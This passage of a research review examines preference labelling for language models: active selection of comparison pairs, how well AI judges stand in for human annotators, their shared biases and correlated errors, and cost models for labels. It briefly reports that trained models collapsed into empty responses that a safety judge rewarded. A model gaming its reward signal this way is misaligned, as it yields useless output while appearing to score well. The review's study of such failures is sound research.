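| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model, which guided the language model | Most disagreement among 100 heads | Current model, 16 per prompt | Gain, size not stated |
| Melikidze and colleagues, older rules | Language model, by DPO | Uncertain pairs or likely best responses | 30 models | Loss |
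| Melikidze and colleagues, new rules | Language model, by DPO | Large gap predicted by an ensemble | 30 models | Large gain |

The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. In DPO, the pair that the oracle labels also trains the language model. It has to provide both new information and a clear example of better and worse writing, and a pair that does one well may do the other poorly.

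DeepMind's method separates these purposes. After each batch of 64 labels, the language model trains on the 64 labelled pairs and on 192 others that the reward model has scored. Most of those 192 pairs combine a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. The method can therefore select pairs for labelling that will improve the reward model, then use the reward model's scores to find clear contrasts for training the language model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model without a reward model, but could not make that approach competitive.

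This would partly explain why choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than random selection in Melikidze and colleagues' DPO tests but succeeded at DeepMind. The explanation is incomplete because the same rule also had no significant advantage over random selection when Melikidze and colleagues used it to train separate reward models. DeepMind's frequent updates may also matter, since they let each label change which pairs the system selects next.

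Large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, though both used DPO, because the two gaps measure different things. Melikidze's ensemble learned from the judge's labels and compared models of very different sizes, so a large predicted gap usually reflected a real difference in quality. Oh and colleagues used an implicit gap, which measures only how training has changed the model's own probabilities, and Yang and colleagues found that it predicts the preferred response poorly.

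### How much of DeepMind's gain comes from selection

DeepMind's tenfold saving comes from both online training and selection, so online RLHF with random pairs is the fairer control. The Weekly Salt newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes that this control narrows the gap but does not close it. Asghari and colleagues do not state how many labels online RLHF with random pairs needs to match the results from 20,000 selected ones.

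The two savings multiply because online training reduces the 200,000 offline labels and selection reduces what is left. If online RLHF needed 100,000 randomly sampled labels, online training would save a factor of two and selection a factor of five. If it needed 40,000, online training would save a factor of five and selection a factor of two. An equal split would give each a factor of about 3.2. For comparison, Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold.

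Their result also needs separate tests of ability, like those that exposed the empty responses, but the paper reports none. The same simulator supplied the labels and measured the win rates. It is a much stronger judge than DeBERTa, but models also collapsed when Skywork was the judge.

A weak baseline can also make selection look better than it is. Guo and colleagues trained a model on a selected tenth of UltraFeedback, and it beat the best checkpoint from training on the whole dataset by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the three scores they report. This comparison does not include a model trained on a random tenth, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of training for less time.

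### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive test would vary the selection rule and the training method separately. It needs at least four arms, combining each selection rule (random or ensemble disagreement) with each training method (DPO or an online reward model). In the DPO arms, the ensemble would only choose pairs, not train the language model. Every arm would use the same starting model and prompts, draw 16 responses to each prompt and update equally often. If selection helped only in the reward model arms, the training method would explain much of the conflict. Further arms could test large gaps and responses from several models.

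People should supply the labels, and a different group should judge the finished models. The researchers should run standard tests of ability on every model. The main result should be the number of labels each arm needs to reach the same win rate, since developers pay for each label. The researchers should also record how long each comparison takes.

The test would need far more runs than usual. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5 judges, win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2 points. With three runs per arm, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm, or 64 runs across four arms. At 1,000 labels per run and $2.20 per label, the training labels would cost about $140,000, which is expensive for a university but small compared with what an AI laboratory spends on preference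 data.

Gleave and Irving suggest a cheaper first step for datasets that already have labels. Researchers could repeatedly add whichever labelled pair most improves accuracy on held-out data. A real acquisition function couldn't do this, because it must choose pairs before seeing their labels, but the procedure would give a rough idea of how much selection could improve accuracy. If it barely beat random selection, a better selection rule would be unlikely to help on that dataset.

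## Can an AI judge stand in for human annotators?

AI labelling works only if AI judges prefer the responses that people would prefer. Active selection aims to make the best use of human labels, but nearly all the experiments testing it used a model in place of human annotators. If models are poor substitutes for people, this weakens both the case for AI labels and the evidence that active selection reduces the number of human labels needed.

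Researchers used AI judges for practical reasons. Muldrew and colleagues compared several selection rules over many random seeds and considered human judgement impractical at that scale. Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid paying annotators in every round. Melikidze and colleagues say they aim to compare many rules under controlled conditions, not to fully replace human judgement.

### The oracles in the main experiments

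| Experiment | Oracle | How it picks the winner | What scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Compares the two responses and gives a reason | GPT-4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Public reward models trained on human labels | The higher score always wins | The same reward models |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini Pro, trained on human preferences | Random draw, with odds set by the scores | The same simulator |
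| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human feedback | Random draw, with odds set by the scores | The same simulator |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A large language model | Rates each response on four qualities, and the higher average wins | Standard benchmarks |
| Xu and colleagues (CoAct) | GPT-5 with reference answers | Judges the pair against the reference answer | Test questions with known answers |

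The choice of oracle can change which method performs best. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) compared methods using a reward model that always gave the same answer, then repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, Muldrew's method learned quickly at first, but online training without active selection overtook it, while XPO, another active method, finished ahead of online training. Both outcomes were the opposite of those with the reward model. The paper's own active method did best with GPT-4o mini, so the result isn't evidence against active selection in general. But a ranking of selection rules found with one oracle may not hold with another, or with human annotators.

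### What a simulated annotator leaves out

Human annotators get tired, and their answers may get worse over a session if a selection rule sends them one close comparison after another. They may also skip pairs they cannot judge or take days to reply. Their standards change when the developer rewrites the instructions, or when they have seen enough good responses to expect more. These problems can do more damage in active selection than in random selection, because each label influences which pairs the learner selects next.

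Disagreement between people is harder to imitate than inconsistency. Asghari and colleagues point out that their simulator is much larger than the model being trained, so its choices are more complex than any the learner could produce, which may also be true of human choices. The simulator also gives inconsistent answers, but its random draws all come from a single set of scores, so they don't represent people with different preferences.

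Suppose that 70% of people like short answers and 30% like detailed ones. For each pair, the simulator would pick the short answer with 70% probability, whereas a real annotator who likes detail would pick the detailed answer almost every time. If that annotator labelled a whole batch of 64 pairs, the learner would move towards detailed answers and choose its next pairs accordingly. No experiment with a single simulator can show how well a selection rule performs when annotators differ in this way.

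### How often judges agree with people

Early checks on AI judges were small. In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues tested how often a model repeats its own label on 50 pairs, and found that GPT-4 did so over 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60%. A judge that repeats itself 60% of the time can be right on at most 72% of pairs, and at 90% the limit is 95%. But consistency doesn't show that a judge agrees with people, since one that always picked the longer response would repeat itself every time. For evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people, Muldrew and colleagues relied on Rafailov's earlier work on summaries, in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

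Newer studies compare AI judges with people on other tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and a judge decided whether a response broke a particular rule. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), caregivers and specialists compared dialogue about dementia care. *SABER-Math* (2026) tests judgements of which document is more relevant to a mathematical query. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts compared the output of models meant to assist scientists.

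| Study | Human labels | Judge's agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 items, 180 comparisons with six annotators | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 pairs, majority of three | 81.3% | 0.64 |
| *SABER-Math* | 200 pairs | 78.0% | Not given |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | 100 samples, majority of three experts | 75.3% | 0.44 |

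The samples are small, and with 100 comparisons the margin of error is about 8 points. Raw agreement can also mislead because some of it happens by chance. In the co-scientist study, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. These values imply chance agreement of 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, probably because Gemini more often chose whichever option was popular overall.

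Measured agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with one person or with a majority. Suppose that annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Two of them agree on 68% of response pairs, but each agrees with the majority of three others on 74%, because the majority is more reliable. A judge no better than a person would therefore seem to agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it were compared with the majority.

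*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares an AI judge's agreement with human annotators to the agreement between human experts. GPT-5.4's judgements had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of annotators, while pairs of experts averaged 0.724. The paper concludes that the judge reached 67% of the human level of agreement, which is probably an overestimate. The newer GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.591.

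### Position, length and self-preference

An AI judge may favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, even when the prompt warns against this bias. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on RewardBench pairs with such a warning, and all nine still favoured the response labelled A.

Randomising the order works better. Suppose a judge picks the better response on 80% of pairs and whichever response comes first on the rest. With random order, it is right 90% of the time, and its errors favour no particular kind of response, so they tend to cancel out in training. Asking about each pair in both orders, as *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) does, would also identify the 20% of pairs the judge cannot decide. The developer could count these as ties or send them to people, but would pay for twice as many AI judgements.

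Length bias is easier to correct in an evaluation than in training labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adjusting for length lowered the win rates on summaries by 12 points, whether the model was trained on human or AI labels. People judged those summaries, so human judges also favored longer ones. The adjustment gives a fairer estimate of quality, but it comes after training, when the model has already learned to write longer summaries. Some judges favor shorter responses instead, and the safety judge in Oh's experiment rewarded empty ones.

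Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or a closely related model. To measure it, researchers need people to judge the same pairs, because the judge's own model may have written the better response. The UltraFeedback project's comparison of GPT-4 with people is related, since GPT-4 had supplied most of the training labels. However, the 3-point difference in win rate could be due to chance.

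A judge from another model family may not favour the trained model's own writing, but it is likely to share many of that model's mistakes. In Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation between judges' errors was only slightly lower across families (0.39) than within a family (0.44).

A judge can also be too lenient or too strict. In the user-experience study, GPT-5.4 accepted 43% of the items that annotators had rejected. Adding a one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the agreement between experts. The judges in the co-scientist study were too strict when they checked answers against written criteria, so the same instruction would probably have made them worse. Leniency matters less when a judge compares two responses, because it raises both scores.

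### Why more judges may not help

Developers often collect votes from several models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. How far this works depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. The *effective* number of judges, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average, follows from

$$\frac{1}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

where *n* is the actual number. The second term is random error, which shrinks as the developer adds judges. The first is shared error, which stays the same. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

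Kohli found correlated errors among nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The panel of nine matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model matched it on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

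Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily barely helped. Across four datasets, the best reliable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

The task was not preference labelling, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the same nine models were still equivalent to only two independent judges, even though their majority vote was right on 92.7% of them.

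Newer models are more accurate but may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.20.

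Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, because every good judge appears to fail on a mislabelled pair. If 5% of the labels were wrong, each judge's apparent error rate was 8%, and the three judges otherwise made unrelated errors, the correlation would also be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference to them. However, 5% bad labels would also create a correlation of about 0.1 between frontier and open-weight judges, above the measured 0.07, so bad labels are probably not the whole explanation.

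Shared errors can also make an experiment look more conclusive than it is. When ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, a researcher may treat the 1,000 votes as separate observations. In repeated samples from one category of RewardBench 2, Hossain and colleagues found that treating votes this way produced a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

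If all the AI judges make the same error, collecting more of their labels cannot reveal it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors they share.

### The reply that people are biased too

Supporters of AI labels can point out that human annotators also make mistakes. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed with each other on 88.9% of 90 comparisons, only about 2 percentage points more than they agreed with the AI judge, and the difference is smaller than the margin of error. If a judge agrees with people as well as another person does, it seems unfair to hold it to a higher standard.

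This reply is convincing for a single label but less so for a large dataset. Two people who each mislabel 10% of pairs often mislabel different ones, and a dataset like HelpSteer3 combines labels from more than 6,400 annotators. A million labels from one judge all share that judge's biases. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on an item are equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the dataset, while nine AI judges are equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

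That comparison favours people, however, because the human majority defines the right answer. If nearly everyone preferred confident answers to accurate ones, that preference would not count as an error. The calculation also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it leaves out mistakes that one person makes repeatedly.

Whether a common human preference is a bias depends on what the label is for. Labels should reflect users' preference for confident answers if the developer wants to know which answer users will like, but not if the developer wants to know which answer is true. An AI judge that checks the facts may do better than human annotators for the second purpose.

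### Facts, expertise and values

The evidence for AI judges is strongest on tasks where someone can check the answer. GPT-5 worked about as well in CoAct without the reference answers as with them, and the best judge in Kohli's test was right on 95.5% of RewardBench pairs. These results provide little evidence about tasks without a known answer. RewardBench 2 is also a doubtful measure of agreement with people because, as Kohli notes, language models produced the reference labels for several of its categories.

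In tasks that need expertise, AI judges may be more useful for finding faults than for making the final choice. When experts in the co-scientist study found that an answer failed a written criterion, the three judges agreed with them 89–98% of the time, but the judges also rejected answers that the experts accepted. A developer could have a judge screen the answers and pay experts to review only those it rejects, though this would miss the 2–11% of faults that the judge passes.

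Judges are also more reliable when the difference between the two options is large. *SABER-Math* reports that judges agreed with annotators on 78.0% of pairs overall and 86.3% of pairs ranked far apart. This supports using judges for the clear cases, if a developer can identify them.

On questions of value, however, better models may not bring better agreement. The three frontier judges were 26 points more accurate than the small open-weight ones on RewardBench 2. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, they matched the labels 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the small models. The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60, so they tended to disagree with the labels on the same pairs. The labels may be wrong on those pairs, or the frontier models may share a standard of safety that differs from the one behind the labels. A majority vote cannot show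 which explanation is right, and it matched the labels on only 68% of pairs, less than the judges' average.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested AI judges on people's preferences about advertising in AI answers. A majority vote of eight judges with no special training did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The human labels seem to have contained information about people's tastes that the eight judges lacked.

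When people legitimately differ, a soft label, such as a probability of 0.6 for response A, records the disagreement that a single winner would hide. But AI judges are poor at estimating how much people disagree. In Kohli's main dataset, disagreement among the nine models had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people. A developer who sends people only the pairs on which AI judges disagree will therefore miss many of the pairs on which people disagree.

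### Active selection with real annotators

No published experiment appears to compare active with random selection while people label a language model's new responses during training. Xu and colleagues describe human assessment as a step in CoAct, but they used GPT-5 for it in their experiments. Melikidze and colleagues leave an interface for human annotators to future work.

The closest tests used existing human labels. Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from selection on Reddit summaries, while Zhao and Jun found that their greedy rule helped on Anthropic's data. Existing labels include real disagreement and mistakes. But the annotators labelled an ordinary mixture of pairs, so their labels don't show how people would perform if a selection rule sent them mostly difficult ones.

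A modest experiment with human annotators would be affordable. Muldrew's summarisation test compared four rules over nine seeds, with 512 labels per run, or 18,432 labels. At the 2023 price of $0.67 per label, human labels would cost about $12,000. Having people judge each final model on 1,024 test prompts would add about $25,000. If all the runs proceeded in parallel and labels arrived weekly, the four rounds would take about a month. The researchers could also record how long each pair took and how often annotators skipped one, and could show some pairs again a week later to see whether the answers changed.

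## When does each approach cost less?

The simple model below puts the costs of labels, computation, waiting time and checking on one scale. Its numbers are illustrative unless the text gives a source.

### When selection pays for itself

Suppose that random selection needs *g* times as many labels as an acquisition function to reach the same result. A label costs *h*, and choosing it adds *s* in computation. Selection costs less if *h* + *s* is below *gh*, or

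$$s < (g-1)\,h$$

Muldrew's saving of about a third on film reviews corresponds to a *g* of 1.5. At that rate, a developer could spend up to $10 choosing each comparison for a $20 expert label and still break even, but only half a cent if an AI label costs one cent. Selection therefore saves the most money when labels are expensive. However, the experiments that reported the largest savings used AI labellers.

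The extra processor time in Oh's experiment cost an estimated $0.19 per cycle. At that cost, with one label per cycle and a *g* of 1.5, selection would save money if each label cost more than $0.38. But if *g* is 1, as Oh's results suggest for that rule, selection never saves money.

If selected pairs cost *k* times as much to label as random ones, the limit falls to (*g* − *k*)*h*. With a *g* of 1.5, there is no saving left if selected pairs take annotators 50% longer than random ones.

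Selection also takes several rounds, while a developer can collect random labels all at once. For 1,000 selected labels at $20 each, a *g* of 1.5 saves $9,810 after the cost of computation. If collecting them takes ten rounds instead of one, selection still costs less as long as retraining and delay cost less than $1,090 for each of the nine extra rounds. At $0.67 per label, that limit falls to $16.

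Fewer rounds of labelling may be enough. In the RLTHF experiments, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 4.2% by spreading human labels over several batches instead of collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so the researchers recommend about two batches. The extra rounds also add no cost if the developer would have collected labels for randomly chosen responses in rounds anyway to keep the responses fresh.

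### The price of an error-free label

If errors are independent, a label that is wrong with probability *e* is worth at most (1 − 2*e*)² of an error-free label, as in the theorem behind CoAct. Dividing the label's price by this factor gives the minimum price of matching one error-free label. That minimum is $4 for a $1 human label with a 25% error rate, and about 31 cents for a 5-cent AI label with a 30% error rate.

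Figures from the Skywork project allow a rough check. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost $0.10 to $0.70. In a budgeting example, they assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label guided by human labels. They also relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels agreed with the originals. In the table, every disagreement counts as an error and every AI label is priced at $0.05.

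| Labeller | Agreement, objective pairs | Price per equivalent | Agreement, subjective pairs | Price per equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | $1.30 | 76% | $1.85 |
| AI alone | 75% | $0.20 | 63% | $0.74 |
| AI guided by human labels on similar pairs | 93% | $0.07 | 84% | $0.11 |

AI labels without human guidance are 6.5 times cheaper than human labels on objective pairs but only 2.5 times cheaper on subjective ones. The last row leaves out the cost of the human labels that guide the AI. The comparison may also favour AI, because the people who made the original labels could use AI tools.

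Liu and colleagues' example of a $50,000 budget costs more than $50,000. It spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and $25,000 on 500,000 guided AI labels, which leaves nothing for the several million automatic checks it also includes at $0.01 each. Halving the number of AI labels would pay for 1.25 million checks.

### When more AI labels stop helping

The price per equivalent leaves out shared bias. Suppose a developer wants to know how strongly people prefer short answers to detailed ones, and scores each label as +1 for short or −1 for detailed. The average of *m* human labels has an expected squared error of *v*/*m*, where *v* is the variance of one label. With enough AI labels, random error disappears, but a shared bias of *b* leaves a squared error of *b*². People therefore beat even unlimited free AI labels if

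$$m > \frac{v}{b^2}$$

With a *v* of 1 and a *b* of 0.05, this takes just over 400 human labels. With that bias, the judge picks the short answer 52.5% of the time when people pick it 50% of the time. A bias of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 100 labels, and a bias of 0.01 raises it to 10,000.

This threshold applies to one question and assumes that the human labels are unbiased. If a judge has a separate bias in each of 50 subjects, people must provide about 400 labels per subject, or 20,000 in total. A preference dataset covers many such questions, so AI labels can still cost less overall.

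In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a reward model trained with AI checking and correction alone scored 74.5 after eight rounds, compared with 83.0 when human labels guided the process. They call the AI-only result a plateau, although the score was still rising slowly in the last rounds.

A developer can also use human labels to correct the AI's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) estimates that a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge. With $20 expert labels, this is worth as much as selection with a *g* of 1.5, and the experts don't have to label unusually difficult pairs. The estimate is for evaluating models, but the gain in training could be different.

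### What it costs to check a judge

The developer doesn't know the judge's bias in advance, and detecting a small one is expensive. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), detecting a preference that differs from an even split by δ takes about 2.63/δ² human judgements, with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level. If the AI's own rate is known precisely, the same formula gives about 4,200 human labels to detect the 2.5-point bias in the example. That is ten times the number at which people would beat the judge, so for a single question it is cheaper to ask people directly. Checking the judge for bias makes sense when the developer will use it on many datasets, or when the bias is large enough to detect with few labels. A 10-point bias takes only about 263.

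A small check against human responses can therefore understate a model's bias. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example in which 500 paired survey responses produce an estimated bias of 0.002. With the example's variance of 0.04, it would take 10,000 human responses to match the model's accuracy. But if the paired responses are uncorrelated, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.013, so the bias could be as large as 0.028, and about 50 human responses would then be enough.

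In RLTHF's still smaller check, people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or about 160 of Anthropic's 161,000, all from the group the AI is most likely to have labelled correctly. A sample of that size would reliably detect only a bias of about 13 points or more, and it would miss errors among the difficult pairs.

Random human checks give better protection against errors that AI judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method in which people label 5–15% of the items (500 to 1,500 labels). Its statistical guarantees held even when all the AI judges failed together on about 8% of items, because the guarantees depend on how the method randomly selects items for people to check, not on the judges' accuracy.

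Set-up time matters most in small projects. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) suggests that for fewer than 1,000 lines, writing prompts and training models may take more time than the AI saves. However, its estimate of A$87,500 for human labels on 42,000 lines looks ten times too high. At the stated speed of 120 lines an hour and pay of A$25 an hour, having one annotator label each line would cost A$8,750.

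### Tests at equal cost

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal budgets on human and synthetic preference data. They assumed that a human pair cost $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project, and calculated that a synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They used the data to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first by imitation and then with DPO.

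At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and further spending sometimes made the model worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not match it on summaries for any of them.

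AI labels gave better helpfulness results at first and human labels gave better results later, which is the pattern shared bias would produce. But the synthetic data also had different prompts and responses, all written by one 8-billion-parameter model, so a lack of variety could have caused the plateau. An AI judge measured the win rates and may have shared some of the labelling judge's preferences.

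The judge voted 32 times on each pair, and these votes made up over 98% of the cost of the synthetic helpfulness data. Repeated votes reduce random error but not shared bias, so fewer votes might have worked nearly as well for less money. The budgets leave out the cost of training. All the experiments together used about 9,650 hours of processor time, which costs more than both synthetic datasets at any price above 33 cents an hour.

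Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic pairs did not help. With a $13,000 budget, they spent 95–99% on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. On summaries, the Llama models trained on the mix won 52–56% of comparisons, compared with 72% for the best model trained only on synthetic data and 59% for the best trained only on human data. The experiment pooled the two sources without choosing which pairs people should label, so it doesn't test methods like RLTHF.

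*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared selected human labels with AI labels in bulk. The task was to classify German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, so it involved no preference pairs. One classifier scored 0.703 on a scale from 0 to 1 when trained on 530 selected human labels, and 0.771 when trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. No selection rule reliably beat random selection, but an AI model had already filtered the comments by topic, which may have left less to gain from selection.

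Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the 530 human labels at $44 and the AI labels at $28. They divided the $416 cost of the human study by 5,000 comments, but several people had labelled each comment in the test set. Dividing by all 8,150 judgements gives about 5 cents each, so the 530 human labels cost about $27, almost the same as the AI labels. On the same basis, the human-labelled test set cost about $222, eight times as much as the AI labels it was used to evaluate.

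### General chat, specialist answers and rare languages

The best choice depends on what is being labelled. The table gives the price per error-free equivalent for three cases. The human price for general chat is the earlier estimate for an average-length HelpSteer3 pair. The AI price and error rate come from *Judging the Judges* (2026), which reports a judge with 71.0% accuracy at about $0.001 per evaluation. The other inputs are guesses.

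| Case | Human label | AI label | Human price per equivalent | AI price per equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | $2.20, 25% wrong | $0.001, 29% wrong | $8.80 | $0.006 |
| Medical or legal answers | $20, 10% wrong | $0.05, 40% wrong | $31.25 | $1.25 |
| Low-resource language | $1, 25% wrong | $0.05, 45% wrong | $4.00 | $5.00 |

For general chat, AI labels are so cheap that selecting among them is hardly worthwhile. With a *g* of 1.5, selection would save money only if it cost less than a twentieth of a cent per label. Human labels are more useful for finding biases that AI judges share. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges almost always preferred responses with markdown formatting, while human readers did not, although the test involved only two people and 30 pairs.

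In medicine and law, AI labels still cost much less per equivalent label, but shared bias matters more. If the judge's bias on a drug-safety question is 0.1, just over 100 expert labels, costing about $2,000, would be more accurate than any number of AI labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health. Selection is also most valuable in these fields, as long as it finds pairs that experts can judge quickly. Checking the judge for a 2.5-point bias would cost $84,000 at $20 per label. At $111 an hour, $20 pays for about 11 minutes, so a specialist working 20 hours a week would need about 38 weeks to finish the check.

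In a *low-resource language*, one with little text for models to learn from, AI labels may cost more even without shared bias. In the table's example, human labels become cheaper once the AI's error rate passes about 44%. Near 50%, small differences in accuracy greatly change the price. If a test on 300 pairs found an error rate of 45%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the true rate could be 39%, where an AI equivalent would cost about $1, or 50%, where the labels would be worthless.

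Finding qualified speakers may cost more than paying them. If recruitment costs $5,000, human labels in this example become cheaper than AI labels only after 20,000 labels. But the developer also needs speakers to check the AI. If one round of recruitment covers both jobs, the developer spends the $5,000 either way, and human labels are cheaper from the start.

Published sources give little evidence for several of these inputs. They report experts' hourly pay but not the cost of a medical or legal comparison, and prices for low-resource languages are even harder to find. Judges' biases are rarely measured by subject, and nobody appears to have measured *g* with people labelling a model's new responses. The extra cost of selected pairs would be the easiest input to measure. Timing annotators on 100 selected and 100 random pairs would cost about $400, at $31 an hour and four minutes a pair.
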